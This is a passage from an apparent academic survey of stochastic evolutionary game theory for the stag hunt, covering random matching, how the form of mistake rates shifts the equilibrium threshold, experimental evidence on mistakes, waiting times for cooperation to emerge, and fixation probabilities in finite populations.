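Theorists often take the mistake rate, the number of matches between revisions, or the population size to an extreme in models with random matching. Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof (2009) examine the first two in *Random matching in adaptive dynamics*. Many models ignore matching luck by assuming that everyone plays everyone or that players meet infinitely often before revising their strategies. Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof find neither assumption compelling as stated. They suggest it would be better to argue that luck is small when there are many matches, and they ask when a small amount of luck has a small effect.

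In Robson and Vega-Redondo's model, all-C is the only stable state in a large enough population for any finite number of matches r per revision, however large. With infinitely many matches, the model becomes that of Mailath and colleagues, which selects all-D when a is above 1/2. In that case, the population cooperates if the mistake rate goes to zero before r goes to infinity, and defects if r goes to infinity first.

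Ellison and colleagues illustrate the difference with a stag worth √3 and a hare worth 1, which in our units means a = 1/√3, or about 0.577. Because a is irrational, there are no ties. If two players cooperate, they meet each other in all r rounds with probability 1/(N − 1)^r, and stag then earns more than hare. This probability is positive for every finite r, so a state with two cooperators is outside the basin of all-D. With infinitely many matches, the two meet in a share 1/(N − 1) of rounds, which is too small for stag to earn more, so the state is inside the basin.

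In a population of ten, the number of matches per revision can determine which strategy prevails. Suppose everyone revises at once, and each player chooses the worse strategy with probability 0.01. With one match per revision, two cooperators meet with probability 1/9, and the population favours stag in about 87 percent of periods. With 50 matches, two cooperators must meet in at least 29 of them for stag to come out ahead. The probability of this is about 10⁻¹⁵, so the population almost always favours hare. By a rough count of the likeliest routes between the two states, stag would prevail again only if players made mistakes less often than about once in 100 million choices.

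Ellison and colleagues prove that, at any given mistake rate and except for special payoffs, the stationary distribution with r matches approaches the one with infinitely many matches as r grows. A discontinuity appears only if the mistake rate is taken to zero first. Transitions then come mainly from unrepresentative draws, which are rare but need fewer mistakes than typical draws do. Which limit to use therefore depends on whether mistakes or misleading samples are rarer in the population.

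They also find a class of imitation models in which the order makes no difference. In these, the probability of copying changes continuously with payoffs, and a lone mutant always has some chance of taking over the population without further mistakes. A single mistake can then be enough for the population to leave either uniform state, so the long-run shares depend on how likely a mutant is to take over. This probability is nearly the same for many matches as for infinitely many. Robson and Vega-Redondo's model is outside the class because a lone cooperator always earns less than the defectors, so nobody copies it except by mistake. Hauert and Miękisz's copying rule is also outside the class because it ignores the size of payoff differences.

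The luck of who plays whom also matters when players don't keep making mistakes. *Altruistic behavior pays, or the importance of fluctuations in evolutionary game theory* reports simulations of the stag hunt with 100 and 1,000 players, in which fitter players tend to replace others. For the same starting mix, the share of runs that end with everyone cooperating differs between a finite number of games per replacement and the limit of infinitely many.

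For the other pair of limits, vanishing mistakes and growing populations, Sandholm shows that the order is irrelevant if players choose noisy best replies to the state of the whole population. It remains irrelevant if both limits happen together, at any relative speed. With equally likely mistakes, his result for the stag hunt gives

μ(all-D)/μ(all-C) ≈ ε^{N(1 − 2a)}

as a description of how fast the ratio shrinks or grows. For 100 players and a = 0.4 the exponent is 20, which is also the difference between the 60 mistakes needed to leave all-C and the 40 that clever players need to leave all-D.

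In the formula, both crossings need a number of mistakes proportional to N, about aN in one direction and (1 − a)N in the other, so enlarging the population and reducing the mistake rate both increase the advantage of the same state. In Robson and Vega-Redondo's model, by contrast, the crossing to all-C takes two mistakes and a lucky draw. Rarer mistakes make this route relatively more important, but when players revise one at a time, a larger population makes it less important because the necessary run of lucky draws becomes rarer.

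Sandholm's theorem covers any game with two strategies. When payoffs are linear in the population's mix, as in the stag hunt, the risk-dominant strategy is selected even under several rules that make mistakes rarer when they lose more payoff. The theorem does not extend to imitation, where the two limits can give different predictions, as in the example from his survey.

The theory mostly covers the extremes, where each player has one match per round or plays everyone. To study the cases in between, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues ran about 1.12 million simulations of 20 to 60 players on a circle. Each player meets some of their neighbours and copies the player in view with the highest average payoff. The efficient choice earns 1 against itself and 0 otherwise. The safe choice earns 0.7 against itself and 0.5 against the efficient one, which makes it risk-dominant. Mistake rates ranged from 1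 to 10 percent, far too high for counting mistakes to be reliable.

More interaction made coordination on the efficient choice less likely, whether players had more neighbours or met the same neighbours more often. This fits the theory, since each additional match makes a high average by luck less likely. Efficient coordination was more likely in populations that were large relative to their neighbourhoods. It was also more likely when players could see further along the circle, because success in one place was then visible from more of the others.

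The simulations also suggest that it hardly matters how players break ties or whether some of them skip a revision. This does not contradict Miękisz's result that large populations go back to hunting hare when players revise one at a time, because Alós-Ferrer and colleagues did not simulate that case. They let each player skip a round with a probability of at most 10 percent, so nearly everyone revised together.

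## Does the kind of mistake change which outcome wins?

All the thresholds so far rest on the assumption that players make mistakes equally often in every state of the population. If mistakes are more common when nearly everyone defects than when nearly everyone cooperates, cooperation can win at hare values well above 1/2, and if the reverse is true, it can lose at values well below 1/2. The threshold stays at 1/2 if players make a mistake less often the more payoff they would lose by it, at least in the two-player stag hunt with the same payoffs for everyone. Laboratory subjects avoid mistakes that would lose them a lot, but their mistakes also depend on what they have been earning, which can move the threshold.

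### Bergin and Lipman's objection

Models like those of Mailath and colleagues and of Young do not explain why players make mistakes. Bergin and Lipman (1996) point out in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* that the usual explanation, experimentation, fits badly with a constant mistake rate. Players have little reason to experiment when everyone cooperates, because they already earn the highest payoff in the game, but when everyone hunts hare, trying stag might lead to a higher payoff. If mistakes are instead errors of calculation, they should be more common in complicated situations.

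A small change to the model shows how much the outcome depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose that everyone in a large population plays everyone else and chooses best replies, but makes mistakes with probability ε in states where cooperation is gaining and ε^β in states where defection is gaining. If β = 1/2 and ε is one in 10,000, players make a mistake once in 10,000 choices near all-C and once in 100 near all-D.

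The roughly aN mistakes needed to leave all-D now have probability ε^β each, and the (1 − a)N needed to leave all-C have probability ε each. The ratio of time at the two states is therefore

μ(all-D)/μ(all-C), of order ε^{N(1 − a − βa)}.

It goes to zero, and all-C wins, if

a < 1/(1 + β).

The threshold is 1/2 when mistake rates are equal (β = 1) and 2/3 when β = 1/2. Setting β = (1 − t)/t puts the threshold at any chosen value t. For example, cooperation wins at every hare value up to 0.9 when β = 1/9, and loses at every hare value above 0.1 when β = 9.

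Bergin and Lipman's example has the same best replies as a stag hunt with a = 0.6. They make mistakes rarer in the basin of the efficient state by raising the mistake probability there to a power. In large populations, the prediction reverses once that power exceeds 3/2. This threshold matches the value of 1/β in the notation above when a = 0.6.

The objection also applies to copying. If mistakes near all-D have probability ε^β, the tie for four matched partners breaks in favour of cooperation for any β below 1. At a = 0.6, where it takes four mistakes to leave all-D and two to leave all-C, cooperation wins only if β is below 1/2.

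Bergin and Lipman prove more generally that if mistake rates can vary freely between states, any long-run distribution that is possible without mistakes can also be obtained as the limit of distributions with ever rarer mistakes. In the stag hunt, the limit can therefore be any split of time between all-C and all-D. The split depends only on how likely a move from all-C to all-D is relative to a move back, and this ratio can take any value however rare both moves are. Rare mistakes therefore select an outcome only if the model restricts how their rates vary.

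The restriction can be fairly weak. If mistakes near all-D are always ten times as common as mistakes near all-C, the factor of ten does not shrink with ε, and the stochastically stable state is the same as with equal rates. At a fixed mistake rate the factor can still decide the outcome. With 100 players choosing best replies one at a time and a = 0.6, leaving all-D takes 60 mistakes and leaving all-C takes 40, so the odds of all-C to all-D are roughly

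(10ε)⁶⁰/ε⁴⁰ = 10⁶⁰ε²⁰.

All-C is the more common state when mistakes near it are more frequent than about one in a thousand, and All-D is more common when they are rarer.

### When costly mistakes are rarer

The best-known alternative to equally likely mistakes is the logit rule. A player who would lose d by choosing the worse strategy chooses it with probability

1/(1 + e^{d/η}),

where η is the noise level. At η = 0.1, a player makes a mistake that loses 0.1 about 27 percent of the time, and one that loses 0.5 about 0.7 percent of the time. When η is small the probability is close to e^{−d/η}. The probabilities of successive mistakes multiply, so their losses add up, and the total loss along a path determines how unlikely the path is.

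In a large population where a share x cooperates, a defector who switches to stag gives up a − x. The first mistake out of all-D loses the full a, and the losses shrink to nothing at the tipping point x = a. Adding them up over the whole path gives

N ∫₀ᵃ (a − x) dx = N a²/2.

As the population leaves all-C, each cooperator who switches loses x − a, and these losses add up to N(1 − a)²/2. All-C is easier to reach than to leave when a² < (1 − a)², that is, when a < 1/2. At a = 0.6 the total loss is 0.18N for leaving all-D and 0.08N for leaving all-C, so all-D wins.

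The threshold does not move because a higher hare value both lengthens the path out of all-D and raises the average loss per switch. A fraction a of the population must switch to leave all-D, and each switch loses a/2 on average.

For the logit rule we do not even need the limits. Blume (1994), in *How Noise Matters*, derives the long-run distribution for players who revise one at a time, and for the stag hunt his formula simplifies to

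μ(all-C)/μ(all-D) = e^{N(1/2 − a)/η}.

This holds for every population size and every noise level. With 20 players and a = 0.4, all-C is about 55 times as common as all-D at η = 0.5 and about 485 million times as common at η = 0.1.

Blume also identifies a symmetry shared by the logit rule and equal mistakes. Under both, the odds of choosing one strategy over the other depend on how far ahead it is in payoff, not on which strategy it is. He proves that every rule with this symmetry selects the risk-dominant equilibrium of a two-player coordination game if the population is large enough. For any rule without it, there is some coordination game in which the other equilibrium is selected. The rule with ε and ε^β lacks the symmetry because a player is more likely to hunt stag by mistake than to hunt hare by mistake, even when each mistake would lose the player 0.1.

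### Where logit and equal mistakes disagree

The agreement depends on stag's payoff rising linearly with the share of cooperators. If catching a stag takes three hunters, as in Kamiński and colleagues' model, the average payoff is x² instead, and the tipping point is √a. Blume and Sandholm both analyse payoffs of this shape. Sandholm also considers the probit rule, under which players see each payoff with a normally distributed error. The probability of a large mistake then falls even faster than under logit. In units where a shared stag is worth 1, their formulas give three different thresholds.

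| Mistake rule | Cost of a mistake that loses d | All-C wins if a is below |
|---|---|---|
| Equal mistakes | 1 | 1/4 |
| Logit | d | 1/3 |
| Probit | d²/4 | about 0.37 |

In one of Sandholm's examples a hare is worth 2 and a stag 7, so a is about 0.29. The tipping point is at 53 percent cooperators. All-D therefore has the slightly larger basin, and equal mistakes select it. But near all-C a player who switches to hare loses about 0.71, while near all-D a player who switches to stag loses only about 0.29. Under logit, the payoff losses on the way out of all-C add up to about 0.15N, compared with about 0.10N for all-D. Sandholm calculates that in the long run, with 100 players and a mistake rate of 10 percent, at least 88 hunt hare nearly all the time. Under logit with η = 0.25, all 100 hunt stag nearly all the time.

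Unequal payoffs can also make the rules' predictions differ. Staudigl's (2012) *Stochastic stability in asymmetric binary choice coordination games* studies games between two populations, such as trackers and archers, whose members may have different stakes. His formulas cover the following case, with one member in each population. A share of the stag is worth 1 to the first hunter and a hare is worth 0.3. To the second hunter, the stag is worth only 0.2 and a hare 0.12. Cooperation is risk-dominant by Harsanyi and Selten's comparison, since the product of the losses is 0.056 at mutual cooperation and 0.036 at mutual defection. But the second hunter loses less than the first by leaving either equilibrium, 0.12 at mutual defection and 0.08 at mutual cooperation. Cooperation is easier to break, so the pair ends up hunting hare under any rule that makes mistakes with larger losses rarer. Equally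 likely mistakes give no prediction here, because one mistake is enough to leave either equilibrium.

With three strategies, the two rules can lead to different outcomes even when the players are identical. In *Stochastic stability in spatial games*, Miękisz (2018) places players on a circle, where each plays with two neighbours. Equal mistakes select the same strategy for any number of players. For one choice of payoffs, the logit rule selects a different strategy when there are fewer than 12 players and the same strategy as equal mistakes when there are more.

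### Players who choose how careful to be

Van Damme and Weibull (2002) replied directly to Bergin and Lipman in *Evolution in Games with Endogenous Mistake Probabilities*. In their model, players can reduce their own mistakes through effort. Players with more to lose take more care, so mistake rates differ between states. But as the effort that care requires goes to zero, all the rates shrink at the same speed.

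A simple example shows why. Suppose a mistake loses a player d, and keeping its probability at p takes effort equivalent to a payoff loss of δ ln(1/p). The player minimises the total expected loss, pd + δ ln(1/p), by choosing p = δ/d. In a stag hunt with a = 0.6, the mistake rate is δ/0.6 at all-D and δ/0.4 at all-C. Mistakes are 1.5 times as common at all-C, and because this ratio stays constant as δ shrinks, it does not change which state is stochastically stable.

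Ille's *The Dynamics of Norms and Conventions under Random Matching* reaches a similar conclusion when the exponent of the mistake rate, γ, rises with the potential loss at each uniform state. The total exponent per player is then aγ(a) for leaving all-D and (1 − a)γ(1 − a) for leaving all-C. Both are values of the same increasing function, xγ(x), so the threshold is again 1/2. Ille adds that in games with low stakes, mistakes may never become rare, and the winning equilibrium then has to be risk-dominant by a wider margin.

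All these results assume that players care how much payoff they would lose by making a mistake. *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) argues that this concern for losses, not the cost of control, is why van Damme and Weibull's model still selects the risk-dominant equilibrium. Players who respond to something else may not reach the same outcome.

### When poorly paid players make more mistakes

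Bilancini and Boncinelli (2020), in *The evolution of conventions under condition-dependent mistakes*, assume that the probability of a mistake is ε^g, where the exponent g increases with the player's payoff in the previous round, so players who earned more are less likely to make a mistake. They take the idea from biology, where organisms in poor condition have higher mutation rates. They argue that the same holds for people because those who are well fed and healthy are less likely to slip, and those who are doing well have less reason to experiment.

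In their model, players hunt in pairs. After each round, each pair separates with probability s, and the separated players find new partners at random. Some players can then revise their strategies, choosing the best reply to the previous round's choices while allowing for the chance that they will meet the same partner again.

Lasting partnerships make both uniform states fragile. If a hare hunter in a large all-D population has a partner who has just tried stag by mistake, that partner will still be there with probability about 1 − s, so joining in is worthwhile if 1 − s > a. Likewise, a cooperator in a large all-C population whose partner has just defected will switch to hare if s < a. If s is below both a and 1 − a, a single mistake can move the population from either uniform state to the other, because the members of a converted pair eventually separate and can each convert a new partner.

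When mistakes are equally likely, both states are stochastically stable. Under Bilancini and Boncinelli's rule, the one mistake that matters is less likely at all-C, where everyone earned 1, than at all-D, where everyone earned a, so only all-C is stable. Under their conditions for the stag hunt with a fixed hare value, cooperation wins when a < 1 − s, provided s is below 1/2. If pairs stay together for ten rounds on average, cooperation wins at hare values below 0.9. The hunters in Skyrms's example, with a = 0.75, would cooperate if fewer than one pair in four separated after each round.

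If partners change every round, the same rule can work against cooperation. Leaving either state again takes a number of mistakes proportional to N. A hare hunter earns a whoever the partner is, so every mistake on the way out of all-D has exponent g(a). On the way out of all-C, only the first has the high exponent g(1). After that, some cooperators have met a defector and earned nothing, and these make mistakes with exponent g(0). Each mistake therefore makes another more likely, which Bilancini and Boncinelli describe as a contagion of mistakes. Cooperation wins only if

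a·g(a) < (1 − a)·g(0).

For example, if the exponent is 1 plus the last payoff, the condition becomes a(1 + a) < 1 − a, and the threshold falls to √2 − 1, or about 0.41. The table gives the hare value at which the outcome changes from all-C to all-D in a large population. The last column uses this exponent.

| Chance that a pair separates | Equal mistakes | Costlier mistakes are rarer | Better-paid players make fewer mistakes |
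|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | tie from 0.1 to 0.9 | 1/2 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | tie from 0.3 to 0.7 | 1/2 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | about 0.41 |

The contagion disappears if everyone meets everyone in each round, because no cooperator then has an especially unlucky round. Bilancini and Boncinelli observe that the payoff-dominant state can then win even if it is not risk-dominant. With the same exponent, a player who leaves all-D has earned a, while players who leave all-C have earned between 1 and a. Adding up the exponents along each path gives a threshold of about 0.54.

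### What mistakes people make in experiments

Mäs and Nax (2016), in *A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games*, analysed an experiment in which subjects played a coordination game on networks. In 96 percent of decisions, subjects chose the best reply to what the others had just done. They made mistakes less often when the mistakes would lower their payoff more. This contradicts the assumption that all mistakes are equally likely and fits the logit family, under which the threshold stays at 1/2.

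Subjects also deviated more often when they had received lower payoffs, as Bilancini and Boncinelli note and their model predicts. Some subjects deviated more than others, but this matters less for the thresholds. Blume proves that individual differences do not change the selected state as long as each player's rule has the symmetry described above. Mäs and Nax found little sign that deviations clustered over time or among neighbours, which supports multiplying the probabilities of separate mistakes.

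An experiment by Lim and Neary (2016) was less reassuring. Bilancini and Boncinelli report that its subjects also mostly chose best replies, in a game where groups may prefer different conventions. Subjects deviated less often when the best reply paid well, but the payoff from deviating made no difference. If they were weighing losses, both payoffs should have mattered, because a loss is the gap between them. In a stag hunt, the best reply pays 1 at all-C and only a at all-D. If the same pattern holds there, players deviate more at all-D, and the threshold lies above 1/2 when everyone meets everyone. Deviations were also correlated over time, which the mistake counts do not allow for.

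Lim and Neary concluded that their data fit payoff-dependent and intentional mistakes better than uniform ones. Intentional mistakes, which Naidu and colleagues introduced in 2010, are deviations that could lead the player to a better outcome. In the stag hunt, players at all-D might try stag in the hope of reaching all-C, but players at all-C would have no such reason to try hare. If other mistakes were negligible, cooperation would win at every hare value below 1. Hwang and colleagues (2018), whose experiment Bilancini and Boncinelli also review, found evidence of both payoff-dependent and intentional mistakes. In their game, players who failed to coordinate earned nothing, so players also lost more by deviating from the convention that paid more. It is hard to tell in such a game whether mistakes depend on those losses or on past earnings.

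In *Equilibrium Selection in Network Coordination Games*, by Frey and colleagues (2012), experienced subjects coordinated on the payoff-dominant equilibrium even though it was risk-dominated. According to Bilancini and Boncinelli's summary, an initial deviation led play away from the risk-dominant equilibrium more often than from the payoff-dominant one. A threshold of 1/2 predicts the opposite. The subjects played repeatedly and may have looked further ahead instead of just best-replying to the last round, so the result may reflect the rule they followed as much as their mistakes.

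Best replies do not describe behavior well in every experiment. *Coordination on Networks* (Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues, 2013) compared a tightly clustered network with a random one. The paper's simulations had predicted that clustering would help people reach the efficient outcome, but it did not help the human subjects, who did not follow a pure best-reply rule. The simulations agreed with the laboratory results once they used the subjects' actual rule.

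Frydman and Nunnari (2025), in *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, attribute nearly half of the variability in behaviour in their experimental coordination games to limits on how precisely people process payoffs. Their subjects coordinated more often when payoffs came from a narrower range, as the theory predicts for people who use limited attention efficiently. Players who misjudge payoffs will mostly err when the two strategies have nearly equal payoffs, which again resembles logit or probit. If the misjudgements are equally likely in both directions, the threshold stays at 1/2. But the noise level would change with the range of games people are used to, so a mistake rate from one experiment may not apply to another.

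### From measured mistakes to a threshold

Bergin and Lipman allowed that mistakes may be useless for selecting equilibria, but suggested instead that economists need a model of what mistakes are and why they happen. Measuring mistake rates would also supply the missing restriction on them, and calculating which outcome the measured rates favor takes only a few steps.

Let everyone play everyone and revise one at a time. Suppose that a revising player chooses the worse strategy with probability p while defection is gaining and q while cooperation is gaining. Multiplying the odds along the path, as for the six players earlier, shows that in a large population all-C is more common than all-D if

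a < L(q)/(L(p) + L(q)), where L(p) = ln((1 − p)/p).

If both rates go to zero with p = q^β, the formula becomes Bergin and Lipman's threshold, 1/(1 + β). It also works for the rates of a few percent observed in experiments.

| Mistake rate while defection is gaining | Mistake rate while cooperation is gaining | Threshold for a |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 0.45 |
| 4% | 4% | 0.50 |
| 4% | 2% | 0.55 |
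| 8% | 4% | 0.57 |
| 17% | 4% | 0.67 |
| 26% | 4% | 0.75 |

A twofold difference in mistake rates moves the threshold by only 0.05 to 0.07. If players hunt hare by mistake 4 percent of the time, Miękisz's hunters (a = 0.6) would have to hunt stag by mistake about 11 percent of the time to end up cooperating, and Skyrms's hunters (a = 0.75) would have to do so 26 percent of the time. Any threshold is possible in theory, but one far from 1/2 requires a difference in mistake rates large enough for an experimenter to notice.

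The stag hunt is a good game for measuring that difference, because with a high hare value we can distinguish the explanations that Hwang and colleagues' game could not. At a = 0.75, a player at all-C earns 1 and would lose 0.25 by switching, while a player at all-D earns 0.75 and would lose 0.75. Subjects should therefore deviate more often at all-C if losses govern mistakes, and more often at all-D if past earnings do.

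## How would cooperation start among defectors, and how long would it take?

If each player has 20 partners and a hare is worth 0.22, All-C is the only stochastically stable state, and leaving it would take 16 mistakes. But a population of defectors needs six mistakes in close succession to reach it. At a mistake rate of one in a thousand, the need for six mistakes alone implies a wait of the order of 10¹⁸ rounds. A stochastically stable state can therefore be out of reach for any real population. Whether a single cooperator is likely to take over a population of defectors is a separate question with its own thresholds.

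### How long defectors wait

With N fixed, the wait to leave all-D grows like ε^−(⌊ka⌋+2) as the mistake rate ε falls, because leaving takes ⌊ka⌋+2 mistakes with matched rivals. With ε = 0.001 and k = 4 partners, the wait is on the order of 10⁶ rounds if the hare value a is 0.2 and 10⁹ rounds if it is 0.3.

Because the number of cooperators changes by at most one per round, we can also calculate the actual wait, which depends on N as well. It is very nearly

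T ≈ (1/ε) × Σ_j [down(1)/up(1)] × … × [down(j)/up(j)],

where j runs from 0 to N − 1 and the term for j = 0 is 1. The first mistake takes 1/ε rounds on average. The sum is large when small groups of cooperators are much more likely to shrink than to grow.

For ten players with four partners each, the formula gives about 380,000 rounds at a = 0.2 and about 1.1 billion at a = 0.3, close to the estimates from the mistake counts. For 100 players at a = 0.2, it gives about 5 × 10¹³ rounds. In this larger population, a cooperator wins only 3 percent of comparisons when there are two cooperators, 25 percent when there are ten, and half when there are about 21. If every hunter reconsiders once a season, so that a season has N rounds, the wait at a = 0.2 is about 38,000 seasons for ten players and 500 billion for 100. For 100 players, the wait would be even longer if mistakes were rare enough for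 the mistake counts to apply.

The number of partners matters even more. The table gives waits at a hare value of 0.22 and a mistake rate of 0.001.

| Partners | Mistakes to leave all-D | Rounds, from the mistake count alone | Rounds among 100 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 10⁶ | about 5 × 10¹³ |
| 20 | 6 | 10¹⁸ | about 10²⁹ |
| 99 | 23 | 10⁶⁹ | about 10⁴⁵ |

When everyone plays everyone, cooperation starts sooner than the number of mistakes required suggests. A lone cooperator lasts about 100 rounds before it becomes the focal player and switches back to defecting, and the next mistake can occur in any of those rounds.

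Fewer partners therefore speed the start of cooperation, because a cooperator needs fewer others to look successful. Two mistakes are enough to start it if a day's hares from all k partners are worth less than one shared stag (ka < 1). At a = 0.22 this holds for two, three or four partners. Four is the quickest, since two cooperators are then more likely to meet. A single partner is too few, because cooperators then lose every comparison. Having few partners also makes cooperation easier to lose. Leaving all-C takes four mistakes with four partners and 78 with 99.

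### Can one cooperator take over?

In the calculation so far, even the smallest lead decides who copies whom. *Emergence of Cooperation and Evolutionary Stability in Finite Populations* (Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, 2004) studies the opposite case, in which the game has only a slight effect on who spreads. Everyone plays everyone, and at each step one player reproduces, with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random player. Fitness is 1 − w + w × (average payoff), where w is the intensity of selection.

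If the game had no effect at all, a lone mutant's descendants would take over the population with probability 1/N. Nowak and colleagues say that selection favours a takeover if its probability is higher than that. For a lone cooperator the probability is

ρ_C = 1/(1 + Σ_j (g₁/f₁) × … × (g_j/f_j)),

where j runs from 1 to N − 1, and f_i and g_i are the fitness of cooperators and defectors when there are i cooperators.

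For very small w, each ratio g_i/f_i differs from 1 by about w times the payoff difference. The state with i cooperators appears in N − i of the products, so its payoff difference counts N − i times. A cooperator in that state earns (i − 1)/(N − 1) on average and a defector earns a. Selection therefore favours the takeover if

Σ_i (N − i) × [(i − 1)/(N − 1) − a] > 0,

which simplifies to

a < (N − 2)/(3(N − 1)).

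Nowak and colleagues' general condition gives the same result for the stag-hunt payoffs. In large populations the bound is 1/3. The general version, known as the one-third rule, is that a strategy's tipping point must lie below 1/3. The bound is below 1/2 because a takeover has to pass through the states with few cooperators, and those states count most.

Exchanging the roles of the strategies shows that selection favors takeover by a lone defector when a > 2(N − 2)/(3(N − 1)). In large populations this threshold is 2/3, and when a is between 1/3 and 2/3, a lone mutant of either type is less likely to take over than a neutral mutant.

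*Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* by Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues (2004) shows how to compare the two. The ratio of the probabilities, ρ_C/ρ_D, is the product of f_i/g_i over all the mixed states. Every state now counts once, so under weak selection cooperators are the likelier replacers if

a < (N − 2)/(2(N − 1)).

Mailath and colleagues' model gives this same cutoff when players compare averages. If mutations are rare, the cutoff also determines which uniform state is more common in the long run. *Mutation—selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies* (Antal, Traulsen and colleagues, 2008) finds that in a large population under weak selection, the mutation rate does not affect which of two strategies is more common.

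The next table sets these results for a large population beside the mistake counts for matched rivals.

| Hare value | Selection favours takeover by | Likelier replacer | Stable state, 4 partners | Stable state, 5 partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | a lone cooperator | cooperator | all-C | all-C |
| 0.3 | a lone cooperator | cooperator | both | all-C |
| 0.45 | neither | cooperator | both | all-D |
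| 0.6 | neither | defector | all-D | all-D |
| 0.7 | a lone defector | defector | all-D | all-D |

At 0.45, a lone cooperator is less likely to take over a population of defectors than it would be by chance alone, and a lone defector is even less likely to take over a population of cooperators. The population therefore spends most of its time cooperating, even though selection opposes the switch from defection to cooperation.

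Nowak and colleagues use the result to redefine evolutionary stability for finite populations. A resident strategy is stable if it resists both invasion, meaning that a lone mutant earns less than the residents, and replacement, meaning that the mutant's probability of taking over is below 1/N. In a large population under weak selection, hunting hare is stable by this definition only if a hare is worth more than a third of a hunter's share of the stag.

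Selection favours a lone cooperator only slightly. With 100 players, a = 0.2 and w = 0.01, it takes over with a probability of about 1.06 percent, compared with 1 percent for a mutant that the game does not affect. Yet the wait for a takeover is short compared with those in the earlier table. If a mutant appears once in a million rounds, the first takeover comes after about 94 million rounds. Under Hauert and Miękisz's copying rule, with a mistake rate of one in a million and four matched partners, the wait would be about 5 × 10²⁰ rounds. Weak selection makes it easy to leave all-D because the first cooperators are at only a slight disadvantage, so random drift can carry them to takeover.

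The rule also applies to repeated games. Nowak and colleagues had in mind tit-for-tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. It earns the same as Skyrms's Trigger against itself and against constant defection. With Skyrms's payoffs and n rounds on average, the tipping point is 1/(n − 1), so selection favours a lone reciprocator in a large population only if pairs play more than four rounds on average. Skyrms's pairs play 2.5. With Nowak and colleagues' payoffs, the minimum is three rounds in a large population, 6.75 in a population of four and 10.5 in a population of three.

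### When selection is stronger

The one-third rule requires selection to be weak relative to population size. *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* notes that one must take the limit of weak selection before the limit of large population size, and suggests that a similar rule may not hold when population size fluctuates.

For any fixed w, a lone cooperator is unlikely to take over a large enough population. With a = 0.2 and w = 0.1, selection favours its takeover in populations from four players to a little over 500. The advantage is greatest at about 160 players, where the probability of takeover is almost one and a half times 1/N. Nowak and colleagues describe the same pattern for tit-for-tat. Very small populations are bad for cooperators because helping a competitor puts the helper at a disadvantage, and in very large ones selection against the first few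 cooperators is too effective. In a coordination game that Taylor and colleagues analyse, selection favours the takeover in populations of 10 to 76 players and opposes it at all other sizes.

If the game makes up half of fitness (w = 0.5) and a = 0.3, a lone cooperator among 100 players takes over about once in 1,300 attempts, compared with once in 100 by chance. Among 1,000 players, it takes over about once in 2 × 10¹⁸ attempts. Antal and Scheuring, in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, show that in any game with two stable uniform states, a lone player's chance of taking over shrinks exponentially with population size N, whichever strategy it plays. By their formula, the two strategies in a large population with w = 0.5 are equally likely to replace each other at a ≈ 0.47 instead of 1/2. This value falls towards 1/e, or about 0.37, as w approaches 1.

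Successful takeovers are fast, however. Antal and Scheuring find that their average duration grows like N ln N in such games. A mutant unaffected by the game would need N(N − 1) steps to take over, which is 9,900 for 100 players. A group of cooperators that lingered below the tipping point would die out, so the groups that succeed are those that grew past it quickly by chance.

They also prove that a successful takeover by cooperators takes just as long as one by defectors. The proof covers every chain that moves one step at a time, so it applies to Hauert and Miękisz's model too. Nearly all of the waiting time passes between attempts, while the population appears stable.

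### Few hunts between decisions

Having few partners speeds the start of cooperation in Hauert and Miękisz's model, but under other rules having few encounters only helps defectors. In *Time Scales in Evolutionary Dynamics*, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez let s random pairs play before each reproduction and then reset all payoffs to zero. Suppose s = 1 in a stag hunt where cooperators make up a share x of a large population. The one pair consists of two cooperators with probability x², and then a cooperator reproduces. Otherwise a defector reproduces, because a cooperator paired with a defector earns nothing. Cooperators therefore supply a share x² of the offspring but make up a share x of the players who die. Since x² is smaller than x, cooperation declines from every mixed state, at every hare value above zero.

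Roca and colleagues simulated 100 players in a stag hunt where the replicator equation puts the tipping point at 49 percent cooperators. The simulations reproduced that tipping point only when about 100 pairs played between reproductions. With ten or five pairs, the tipping point was higher, and with one pair, defection was the only attractor. This shift hardly depends on population size, and it is smaller but still present when players also have a source of fitness outside the game. *Altruistic behavior pays, or the importance of fluctuations in evolutionary game theory* reports simulations of 1,000 players in a game whose tipping point should be at one half. With a single game per update, everyone ended up defecting from every starting mix.

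Playing only a few hunts between updates changes where the population ends up rather than how soon it gets there. The review *Evolutionary game theory* (2009) reports that in the stag hunt, the time to reach a uniform state is proportional to N regardless of the number of games between updates.

The two results on scarce encounters differ because chance meetings between cooperators have different effects in the two models. When each player copies one other player, a single meeting between two cooperators can convert a defector. In Roca and colleagues' model, that meeting gives cooperators one reproduction, but every mixed pair gives defectors one. Fewer encounters therefore help cooperation start only if players can see who succeeded and someone copies them.

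### Neighbours and relatives

Keeping the same partners can shorten the wait far more than having few of them. Suppose 100 hunters stand in a circle and each plays only with its two neighbours. In every round one hunter chooses a best reply to its neighbours, with a mistake rate of 0.001, and a hare is worth 0.22. When one defector tries stag by mistake, its neighbours gain by joining, since one shared stag is worth 1 and two hares are worth 0.44. The lone cooperator would do better to go back to hare, but with probability 2/3 one of its neighbours revises first. Neither hunter in the resulting pair then gains by going back to hare, because each has a partner. The group grows at both ends, adding about one hunter every 50 rounds in total.

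On average, it takes about 1,500 rounds for a mistake to start cooperation spreading, and the cooperators then need at most about 5,000 more to fill the circle. If the same hunters played against everyone, they would wait about 10⁴⁵ rounds for cooperation. Glenn Ellison drew attention to this effect of local interaction in 1993. The speed of the change does not depend on the population's size, because a mistake only has to lead a neighbour to cooperate.

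Local interaction favours whichever choice is risk-dominant. If a hare is worth 0.6, a lone defector's neighbours prefer two hares to one stag, and defection spreads round the circle just as quickly. For a < 1/2, cooperation is also very secure, since undoing it takes 50 mistakes.

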